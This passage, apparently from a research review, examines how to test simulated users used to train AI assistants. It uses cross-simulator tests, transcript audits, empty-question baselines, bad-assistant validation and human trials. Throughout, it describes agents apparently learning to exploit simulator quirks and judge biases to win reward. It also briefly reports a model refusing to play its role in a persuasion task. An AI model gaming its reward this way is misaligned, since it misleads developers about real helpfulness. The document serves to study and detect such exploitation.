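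The reward came from comparing the company's database with the correct final state, so a lenient judge can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The scores alone can't confirm this, because an agent that had only grown used to DeepSeek's wording might also misread other customers. Comparing retail conversations from before and after the peak would help distinguish these explanations.

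*LOGIGEN*'s own headline result lacks this check. Its best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the test and the training. Several of the models it was compared with were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The main training used a temperature of 1.0, so the agent may well have scored about the same with GPT-4.1, but the 79.5% result doesn't show that.

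Researchers can also use the score from the held-out simulator to decide when to stop training. They then need a third simulator for the final test, since they have picked a checkpoint that happened to score well with the held-out one.

### The same test in 2018

Dialogue researchers have compared simulators this way since 2005, when Schatzmann and colleagues proposed training a policy with each simulator and testing it with the others. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) did this for a restaurant-finding system in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They compared an agenda-based simulator with a small neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues between people and an earlier system. They trained five policies with each simulator and tested every policy in 1,000 dialogues with each of the two. The table shows average success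 rates.

| Training | Tested with the neural simulator | Tested with the agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 45.5% | 99.5% |

After 4,000 dialogues, the policies trained with the agenda-based simulator almost never failed with it but failed more than half the time with the neural one. The policies trained with the neural simulator did well with both. Still, between 1,000 and 4,000 dialogues, all five of them improved slightly with the neural simulator and got worse with the agenda-based one, as *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature agent did with its own simulator and another. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the policies were learning to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings.

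A cross-test like this can greatly exaggerate a difference. Kreyssig and colleagues also tested two policies of each kind with people, in 250 dialogues per policy. The policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of dialogues, and those trained with the agenda-based one in 90.0% and 88.5%. The gap was about three points, which could be chance, compared with 51 points with the neural simulator. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because people judged success for themselves and all their goals were achievable. But the agenda-trained policy that reached 90.0% with people had managed only 71.5% with the neural simulator, so its lower score there was probably due in part to the simulator itself.

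### Reading a drop correctly

An assistant may do worse with a held-out simulator simply because that simulator is harder to deal with. Running the untrained assistant with both simulators shows how much harder. *Not Every User Says It All* gives an example from τ²-Bench's retail tasks. A program replaced about 40% of the simulated customer's sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent, a small open model called Qwen3.5-4B, saw them.

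| Agent | Complete replies | Masked replies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 14.7 |
| Trained with complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 12.7 |
| Trained with masked replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 7.8 |

The second agent's success rate drops by 12.7 points when replies are masked, but the untrained agent's drops by even more. Training raised the second agent's success rate by 7.2 points with complete replies and 9.2 with masked ones, so there is no sign that it exploited the easier customer. The third agent has the smallest drop only because it starts lower. This is not evidence of robustness, since it does slightly worse than the second agent even with masked replies.

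Chance variation can also look like exploitation. In the same project, three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. The researchers also compared agents trained with two simulators, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. Someone who tested only after four passes could have reported exploitation, so the comparison needs several checkpoints and preferably several runs.

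The held-out simulator can also malfunction. When *MIMESIS* tested its agents with Claude Opus 5 as the user, the model refused to play its part in a persuasion task, and the program recorded a reward of zero. The paper marks these zeros as uninformative about the agent, but anyone who saw only an average would have missed the problem.

The most serious weakness of this check is that it can't detect when the trained model exploits a habit both simulators share, such as volunteering details in reply to "Anything else?" Another prompted chat model is therefore a poor choice of held-out simulator when the suspected fault is over-helpfulness. A simulator that refuses to answer vague questions would be more informative, as would one trained on human messages, provided it can keep track of the task.

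### Auditing the transcripts

In a transcript audit, an auditor checks conversations for signs that the model is exploiting the simulator. For every answer, the auditor records which hidden details the simulator disclosed and whether the question had asked for them. Exploitation would show up as a large share of details that the question hadn't asked for, or as a share that grows during training.

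M R and colleagues audited the two assistants they had trained to ask about images, one with a patient simulated user and the other with an impatient one. In the audited conversations, a patient user answered one question per hidden detail, giving 667 answers per assistant. The auditor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, saw the full image description and the list of details, and classed each disclosed detail as requested specifically, requested by topic or volunteered. A request by topic names an object or aspect but not the property in question. If a hidden detail is that a road sign is weathered, "Is the sign weathered?" is specific and "What does the sign look like?" is by topic.

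| | Trained with the patient user | Trained with the impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details disclosed in each answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that disclosed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Disclosed details requested specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Disclosed details requested by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Disclosed details volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
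| Answers that stated no preference | 15% | 17% |

M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants get most of their information by asking for it, not simply by exploiting the simulator. The low share of volunteered details is evidence against the crudest form of exploitation, in which the simulator recites its intent whatever the question. The high share of requests by topic makes the rest of their conclusion less certain.

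A topic can be as narrow as a sign or as broad as the whole picture. In the human trial, the trained assistant asked questions such as "What elements should be included in the scene", while the untrained model asked questions such as "What color are the lanterns?" An automated comparison of the two sets found that asking what should be included was characteristic of the trained assistant. If the auditor accepts "the scene" as a topic, hardly any detail of an image can count as volunteered, and a question with almost no content passes the audit.

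The simulator's instructions may have encouraged such questions. They tell it to reply to an open-ended question with "Ask me about one specific thing", and to answer only the most relevant part of a question about several things. These rules favor the broadest question that the simulator will still answer. Only 5% of the questions from the assistant trained with the patient user were deflected, yet 31% of the answers it received contained at least two hidden details. That is at least 0.31 details beyond the first per answer, out of an average of 1.06, so at least 29% of the disclosed details were extras.

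An extra detail in an answer can be a natural reply rather than a leak. For example, one test image shows a road sign with a black horse and buggy facing right, and the list of hidden details counts the horse and buggy and their direction separately. A person asked what was on the sign might well mention both. Broad questions can also be good when the user is looking at a picture and can describe it, and people did get better results with the trained assistant than with the untrained one. The audit therefore doesn't show how much the assistant learned to identify what was missing and how much it learned to ask for descriptions.

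An audit of the untrained assistant would help to answer this, but M R and colleagues audited only the trained ones. If the untrained assistant's questions seldom drew two details at once, that would suggest training had favoured broad questions. The same model also played the user, graded the descriptions and did the audit, so it may have applied the same standard for what counts as answering a question in all three roles. Human labels on a sample would test this. The labellers should judge how broad a question is before they see the answer, because almost any answer can make a question look as if it asked for that information.

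### Replacing the questions with empty ones

M R and colleagues also tested their assistants without letting them ask questions, to see how many of the hidden details they could guess from the request alone. The untrained model recovered 14.8% of the details, and the two trained assistants recovered 13.6% and 18.2%. When they could ask questions, the trained assistants recovered over 75% from a patient simulated user, so they had not just become better at guessing. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the questions themselves and how much from how readily the simulator shares details.

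A content-free baseline can do this by having a program replace every question with "Is there anything else you would like to add?" while the requests, the simulator, the number of questions and the model that writes the final result stay the same. The following results are invented for illustration.

| What the simulator is asked | Hidden details recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| "Is there anything else you would like to add?" every time | 65% |
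| The trained assistant's questions | 80% |

The trained assistant scores 65 points more than one that asks nothing. An assistant that repeated one fixed sentence, knowing nothing about the request, would gain 50 of those points, so only 15 come from the content of the trained assistant's questions. If a paper reported only the first and last rows, all 65 would appear to come from that content.

The 15 points measure the questions' value with this simulator and may understate their value with people. A traveller who answers "No, that's all" to the empty question might still name his airport and price limit when asked for them. The empty questions would then recover very little, and the trained ones could add far more than 15 points. A high baseline shows that empty questions score almost as well as good ones with this simulator, which makes it a poor source of reward for asking good ones.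 It doesn't prove that the assistant's questions are bad.

Researchers can therefore run the baseline on each candidate simulator before training and fix its prompt if the score is high. They should try several wordings, because a simulator may deflect "Anything else?" but answer "Tell me more about what you have in mind." They should report the highest score, since training would tend to lead the model to that wording too.

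A low baseline can be falsely reassuring. M R and colleagues' simulator deflects open-ended questions, so the empty question would probably recover little more than guessing does, even if the trained assistant asked every user about the same topics. A further baseline could be a fixed list of topic questions put to every user, such as what is in the background, what is in the foreground and what the lighting is like. If the list recovered 70% of details and the trained assistant 80%, adapting the questions to the request would account for only 10 percentage points. The assistant might still serve people well, but the list would recover nearly as many details without any training.

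Another simple baseline makes the assistant ask more often. *Not Every User Says It All* did this with a prompt warning the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete. On a set of booking tasks, the agent then asked five times as often after a reply with missing sentences. Success with such replies rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 for the agent trained with complete replies. Reinforcement learning had added 16.8 points, so asking more often was clearly not the skill it had taught.

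The same researchers compared individual questions by branching conversations. They took 150 partly finished dialogues in which masking seemed to have removed something the task needed, and continued each in several ways from the same point. Asking once at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was missing. Branching could also make the content-free baseline more precise. If researchers give the simulator the assistant's question and an empty one in separate branches of the same conversation, any consistent difference in the result must come from the assistant's question.

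### Giving the simulator a bad assistant

The last check tests the simulator before an assistant can exploit it. If a simulated user reacts to a confusing assistant as it does to a helpful one, an assistant in training loses little reward by being confusing. Meshi and Goldman built *ConvApparel* to test for this. They call the method counterfactual validation because it concerns how users would react to an assistant unlike the one in the simulator's training data.

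The comparison needed human conversations, but other researchers can reuse these because the dataset is public. The 897 participants shopped for clothes with an assistant that a program picked at random, choosing a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. The bad assistant was instructed to be unhelpful and tangential, for example by subtly misinterpreting keywords, and its product search used incomplete information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration averaged 0.06 and 0.16, respectively.

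The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt. The second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good assistant, and then all three simulators interacted with the bad one.

The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as the human shoppers had. The test also worked in reverse for the simulator that received examples, which adapted to the good assistant when its examples came only from conversations with the bad one.

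A test of general realism would not have shown that only one of the three simulators failed to react to bad service, because all three were easy to recognise as artificial. Meshi and Goldman also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. Conversations from the three simulators averaged 0.004 on a scale where 1 means certainly human. Even a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was 92% accurate.

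The test uses a language model to rate how frustrated the simulated users were, and its ratings tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. They also agreed only weakly with the frustration that shoppers reported themselves (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers of the same transcripts did no better, at 0.12. The test therefore compares only the frustration that people show, and a simulator could pass it without modelling shoppers who hide their annoyance.

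Meshi and Goldman also tested only one kind of bad assistant. They note that they did not test a repetitive or long-winded one, and those faults matter most for clarifying questions. A designer could have one assistant ask the simulated traveller for his airport three times, and another ask only what it needs to know. If the simulator responds to both with the same good humour, its reactions will not train a model to avoid repetition. Without comparable human conversations, though, this test would show only whether the simulator reacts, not whether it reacts as strongly as people do.

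A fine-tuned simulator that passes with one bad assistant may not cope with every new one, especially if it learned from the outcome-based labels that *Controllable User Simulation* warns about. In that paper's tests on conversations of six or more turns, the variance of the correction weights was 7.19 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.44 for a simulator whose state followed the conversation as it happened. Meshi and Goldman's fine-tuned simulator learned to predict each message from the conversation up to that point, without outcome labels, which may be why it adapted. They did not train any assistants with their simulators, and they leave open how realistic a simulator has to be for training to work.

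## Trials with real people

Suh and colleagues had 283 people compare assistants trained in the same way but with different simulators, to measure how much the simulator matters. Wu and colleagues also tested their assistant with people, but compared it only with untrained assistants, so their results show whether the whole method worked but not how much the simulator contributed.

### One training recipe, several simulators

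All the simulators that Suh and colleagues compared started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, and all the assistants from its 3-billion-parameter sibling. Three simulators role-played from a prompt:

- "Role-play throughout" wrote every user message itself, following a prompt taken from Wu and colleagues' project.
- "Role-play after a real opening" began with a message that a person had sent to ChatGPT, then role-played the rest.
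- "Role-play with personas" also began with a real message, and drew a character at random, such as an impatient user or one who makes a lot of typing errors.

The fine-tuned simulator learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did. It also began with a real opening message.

Each training conversation had at most five exchanges. Two language models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, then scored it from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average of their scores was the reward. The judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant did not. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

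### What people preferred

The human trial compared the untrained model, the model trained with role-play throughout, and the model trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list and answered a few preparatory questions, such as who the readers would be. Then they sent at least five messages, and each time two anonymous assistants replied side by side. The participant picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

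| Comparison | Wins for the assistant named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

With ties counted as half a win, training with the role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit, though the interval doesn't rule out a small one. Participants often found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more natural and more attentive to context, but sometimes too long-winded for a short piece. They praised the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator for thorough, tidy drafts, but complained that it was stiff and overused bullet points.

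The two trained assistants differed both in how realistic their practice replies were and in their opening messages, which were all invented for one assistant and all real for the other. The human trial can't separate the effects of these two differences, but an automated test that included more of the assistants gives some idea of the size of each.

### The same assistants on WildBench

WildBench contains 1,024 real conversations that each end with a user's message. The assistant writes the next reply, and language models check it against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three judge models that had no role in training.

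| How the assistant trained | Requirements met | Wins against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met a share of requirements 7.9 percentage points higher than the one trained with role-play throughout. Real opening messages account for about 3 of those points, since adding them to the role-playing simulator raised the share from 53.6% to 56.6%. Some of people's preference may therefore come from realistic requests rather than realistic answers.

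The last row raises doubts about the need for simulated users, because this assistant was trained without them. It wrote single replies to recorded human conversations, and the same judges scored those replies. On WildBench it did as well as the assistant trained with the best simulator. That test suits it, because WildBench also tests single replies to recorded conversations. When tested with simulated users, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 lower than the simulator-trained assistant. Suh and colleagues did not include it in the human trial, so nobody knows whether people would have preferred the simulator-trained assistant. The method also rewards each reply on its own, which discourages clarifying questions.

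The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the one trained entirely with role-play by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but had no detectable lead in maths or coding. The human trial used only writing tasks, so it probably tested the assistants on the kind of work where they differed most.

Making the role-playing simulator larger did not help. With personas, replacing its model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, and neither clearly beat the assistant trained with the original model in direct comparison. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but the assistant trained with the largest simulator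 won 56.8% of its comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

These intervals account for variation in test conversations and participants, but not for random variation between training runs, because each combination of assistant and simulator was trained only once. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench when the experiment was repeated with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

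### Higher scores that people did not confirm

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, and with an extra simulator that was fine-tuned on later conversations and used only for testing. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100, with the gain over the untrained assistant in brackets.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play throughout | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
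|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 68.5 | 88.5 (+20.0) | 88.7 (+20.2) |
| Role-play after a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 (+19.6) | 87.5 (+24.2) |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 (+16.7) | 84.8 (+21.7) |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 (+12.0) | 82.5 (+21.6) |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 (+11.9) | 82.8 (+21.7) |

The role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points with the simulator it was trained with and 12 with the fine-tuned simulator, so 8 of the 20 points depended on which simulator answered. The gain was still 19.6 points when the simulator role-played after a real opening message. It fell to 12.0 only when the fine-tuned simulator wrote the later messages too, so invented opening messages can't explain the loss.

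The other 12 points are harder to explain. In the human trial, people chose the trained assistant over the untrained model 50.6% of the time, although a developer could reasonably have expected them to notice a 12-point improvement with a held-out simulator trained on human messages.

The judges are one possible reason. The same two models scored the training conversations and all the conversations in this table. If the assistant had learned to write in a way that those judges overrate, it would get the extra points with any simulator, so changing the simulator would not reveal the problem. One of the judges also belongs to the same model family as the assistant and the simulators. On WildBench, which used other judges, the role-play-trained assistant scored only 2.5 points higher than the untrained one on requirements met. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove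 it, because the task was also different.

Overrating by the judges can't fully explain the result, however. Both assistants learned from the same judges, so any tricks they both picked up would cancel out when people compared the two. Yet the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 57.3% of the time. The simulator therefore seems to have made a real difference, although the judges may have exaggerated how much either assistant improved.

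A score and a win rate also measure different things. Suppose training turned 12% of replies from worthless to perfect and left the rest unchanged. The average score would rise by 12 points, but the trained assistant would win only 56% of comparisons, because the other 88% would be ties, each counted as half a win. The tasks differed too, since the simulated users made requests of every kind and the participants only wrote documents.

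Two inexpensive checks would help to settle this. Suh and colleagues have released the simulated conversations, so other judges could score them again. The original judges could score the pairs of replies that participants chose between. If these judges favoured the role-play-trained assistant where participants were evenly split, they would be overrating it.

### Why this trial says little about questions

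The participants judged the writing help as a whole. The published results don't show how often each assistant asked a question or whether the answers improved the document. WildBench can't provide this information because it ends with the assistant's reply, so any question in that reply goes unanswered.

Comparing replies side by side may put questions at a disadvantage. Suppose one assistant asks, "Who is this for?" and the other writes a draft at once. If the participant picks the draft, the assistant that asked loses that turn and its question is dropped from the conversation. If the participant picks the question and answers it, both assistants can use the answer in their next draft. An assistant that had learned to ask excellent questions could therefore score the same as one that had not.

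### CollabLLM's trial

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant one assistant for the whole conversation. They recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, to write the same three kinds of document. They randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants: Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask specific clarifying questions, or the version trained with a simulated user.

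Participants rated the trained assistant's documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. They gave a 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for plain Llama. That difference in percentage points matches the 17.6% increase in user satisfaction reported in the paper's abstract. The trained assistant was also rated highly engaging by 63.8%, compared with 42.6% for plain Llama. The averages were much closer. In Microsoft's summary of the project, Wu and colleagues put the trained assistant 0.12 points ahead of the better of the other two assistants for document quality and 0.14 points ahead for the interaction.

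The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. At those sizes, the 95% interval for the 17.6-point difference runs from about zero to 35 points. The evidence for a difference in engagement is somewhat stronger, with an interval from about 4 to 39 points.

The prompted assistant provides the most useful evidence about questions because it was told to ask them but not trained to. Its users took the longest, which Wu and colleagues attribute to unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking "the same questions over and over". People finished 15.6% faster with the trained assistant than with the prompted one, and 10.4% faster than with plain Llama. One participant praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another had to repeat information already given. Telling a model to ask questions is evidently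 not enough to make them useful. But the trained assistant had also learned to write shorter replies, and the researchers did not report how many questions each assistant asked, so the time saved can't be attributed to better questions alone.

The trial's instructions also made participants behave rather like the simulator. Before the conversation, they had to write at least six short answers to questions about their document. The researchers then asked them to share these notes gradually and to make an effort to answer the assistant's questions. The training simulator is similarly prompted to start with vague requests and provide details when the assistant asks. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges. The trial therefore tested whether questions help a cooperative person who has the answers ready and can't leave early. It could not measure how many people would otherwise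 have ignored a question or given up.

A role-playing simulator produced a better assistant here but not in the trial by Suh and colleagues, who used nearly the same kind of prompt. The reward may explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues penalised long conversations and rewarded engagement, while the judges in the other study scored only helpfulness. The assistant trained by Wu and colleagues was also larger and came from a different model family. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

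### Predicting live results

Developers with a product in use can compare simulated conversations with live ones. *DIAL* does this for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot, whose users bring their own problems. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter simulator on 160,000 sessions with real users. They then trained a discriminator model to tell simulated sessions from real ones, and trained the simulator to prefer messages that the discriminator classified as real. They repeated this twice, each time with a new discriminator.

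The simulators were tested by running 14 versions of the chatbot with them and comparing the results with real use. GPT-5 marked the chatbot messages that had a fault, such as contradicting an earlier statement or repeating a question. Faults appeared in 3.02% of messages in real conversations and between 3.07% and 3.31% with fine-tuned simulators. With prompted simulators the rate was only 0.98% to 2.54%, which again made the chatbot look better than it was.

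A developer choosing between chatbots needs the simulator to rank them correctly, and the results on ranking are less clear. The correlation between simulated and real fault rates was 0.53 for the fine-tuned simulator before it was trained against the discriminator, 0.82 after two rounds of that training and 0.78 after three. A prompted Llama model reached 0.63, so fine-tuning alone brought the fault rate closer to the real one without improving the ranking. With 14 chatbots, the 95% interval is about 0.51 to 0.94 for the highest correlation and about zero to 0.83 for the lowest. These intervals overlap so much that the benefit of the extra rounds is uncertain.

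*DIAL* also compares the simulator's predictions with an A/B test, in which live users get either the old or the new version of a product. The developers had retrained three chatbots to produce fewer faults, using examples of faults from simulated conversations. The table shows the share of messages with a fault before and after retraining.

| Chatbot | With simulated users | With live users |
|---|---|---|
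| A (Qwen-based) | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B (Llama-based) | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C (GPT-based) | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The retraining had made chatbot A worse, and the simulator predicted this correctly. B's live change was in the predicted direction but could be due to chance. The paper claims that all three chatbots changed in the same direction in both tests, but C's fault rate rose with simulated users and fell slightly with live ones. That disagreement could also be due to chance. According to the table, the simulator was the version from before the contest with the discriminator, so the A/B test supports fine-tuning on real conversations but provides no evidence for the extra rounds.

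The chatbots also got worse in simulation, so this is not a case of simulator exploitation. The simulator detected a bad change, but this test can't show whether it would detect a good one. The test also provides little evidence about clarifying questions, because the fault rates combine repeated questions with many other problems.

### A trial of learned questioning

A trial designed for clarifying questions would start with people's own tasks, such as booking a flight they intend to take. The τ-Bench participants were following instructions, and the writers in both document trials had prepared their ideas beforehand.

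When people bring their own tasks, such as booking a trip, researchers have no written record of what each person wanted to check the result against. They can ask each person afterwards what was wrong with the result, and later check whether the traveller kept the booking. Asking people to list their requirements beforehand would provide a record, but it would also prepare them for the assistant's questions. To measure how much this preparation matters, researchers could ask a random half of participants to make a list.

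The program should also assign each person at random to one assistant for the whole conversation, so that only the assistant that asked a question benefits from the answer. Useful comparisons would include:

- the untrained model
- the untrained model with a prompt to ask questions, since a prompt costs almost nothing
- the trained assistant
- the trained assistant with its questions blocked, so that it has to act on the first message
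- an assistant trained in the same way with a different simulator

Blocking the questions, as in M R and colleagues' simulated test, shows how much of the gain comes from asking. Including the last assistant on the list shows whether the choice of simulator mattered.

For each conversation, researchers should count the assistant's questions and record whether the person answered each one, said "I don't know" or "you decide", ignored it, or left. Many "I don't know" replies suggest that the simulator had answers that real people lack, and many departures suggest that the simulator was too patient.

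The results have to include people who quit partway through. Suppose that 10% of travellers give up at each question, and that success depends on the number of answers as it did in the earlier flight example.

| | One question | Four questions |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| People who finish | 90 | 66 |
| Success among those who finish | 70% | 96% |
| Success among everyone assigned | 63% | 63% |

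A survey at the end of the conversation would make the assistant that asks four questions look far better, because a third of its users would never see the survey. Across all users, the two assistants got the same number of people onto the right flight.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect that people prefer one assistant 57% of the time, roughly the difference between the two trained assistants in the trial by Suh and colleagues. They want an 80% chance of finding the preference if it exists, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If every choice is independent and there are no ties, the number of choices they need is

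n = [ 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)) ]² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true preference. For p = 0.57, this gives 1.95 / 0.0049, or about 400 choices.

Five choices by one person are not independent, because somebody who likes short replies will tend to pick the terser assistant every time. If each person makes m choices and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of choices has to grow by a factor of

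1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The trial then needs about 717 choices, or 143 people.

| True preference | Independent choices | People making five choices each |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2,178 | 784 |
| 55% | 783 | 282 |
| 57% | 398 | 143 |
| 60% | 194 | 70 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Asking each person for more choices reduces that number, but only to a limit. At the same correlation and a true preference of 57%, a trial with ten choices per person would still need 111 people, and no number of choices per person could bring that below 80.

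The assumed correlation of 0.2 may be too high. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people per comparison. With about 94 people making five choices each, a correlation of 0.2 would give intervals of about six percentage points on either side, but the published intervals extend about four. Ties explain some of the difference, because counting them as half a win reduces the variance. Even so, the interval for the role-play-trained assistant easily includes a true preference of 53%, and detecting a preference that small would take several times as many participants.

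A trial that gives each person a single assistant needs more people, because each conversation tests only one of the two. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 63% to 70% takes about 710 people in each group, or 1,420 in all, if each brings one task. Detecting a rise in abandonment from 10% to 15% takes nearly as many. At the pace and pay of M R and colleagues' image trial, 1,420 conversations would cost about $2,000 in wages, less than 2% of the cost of training with live users.
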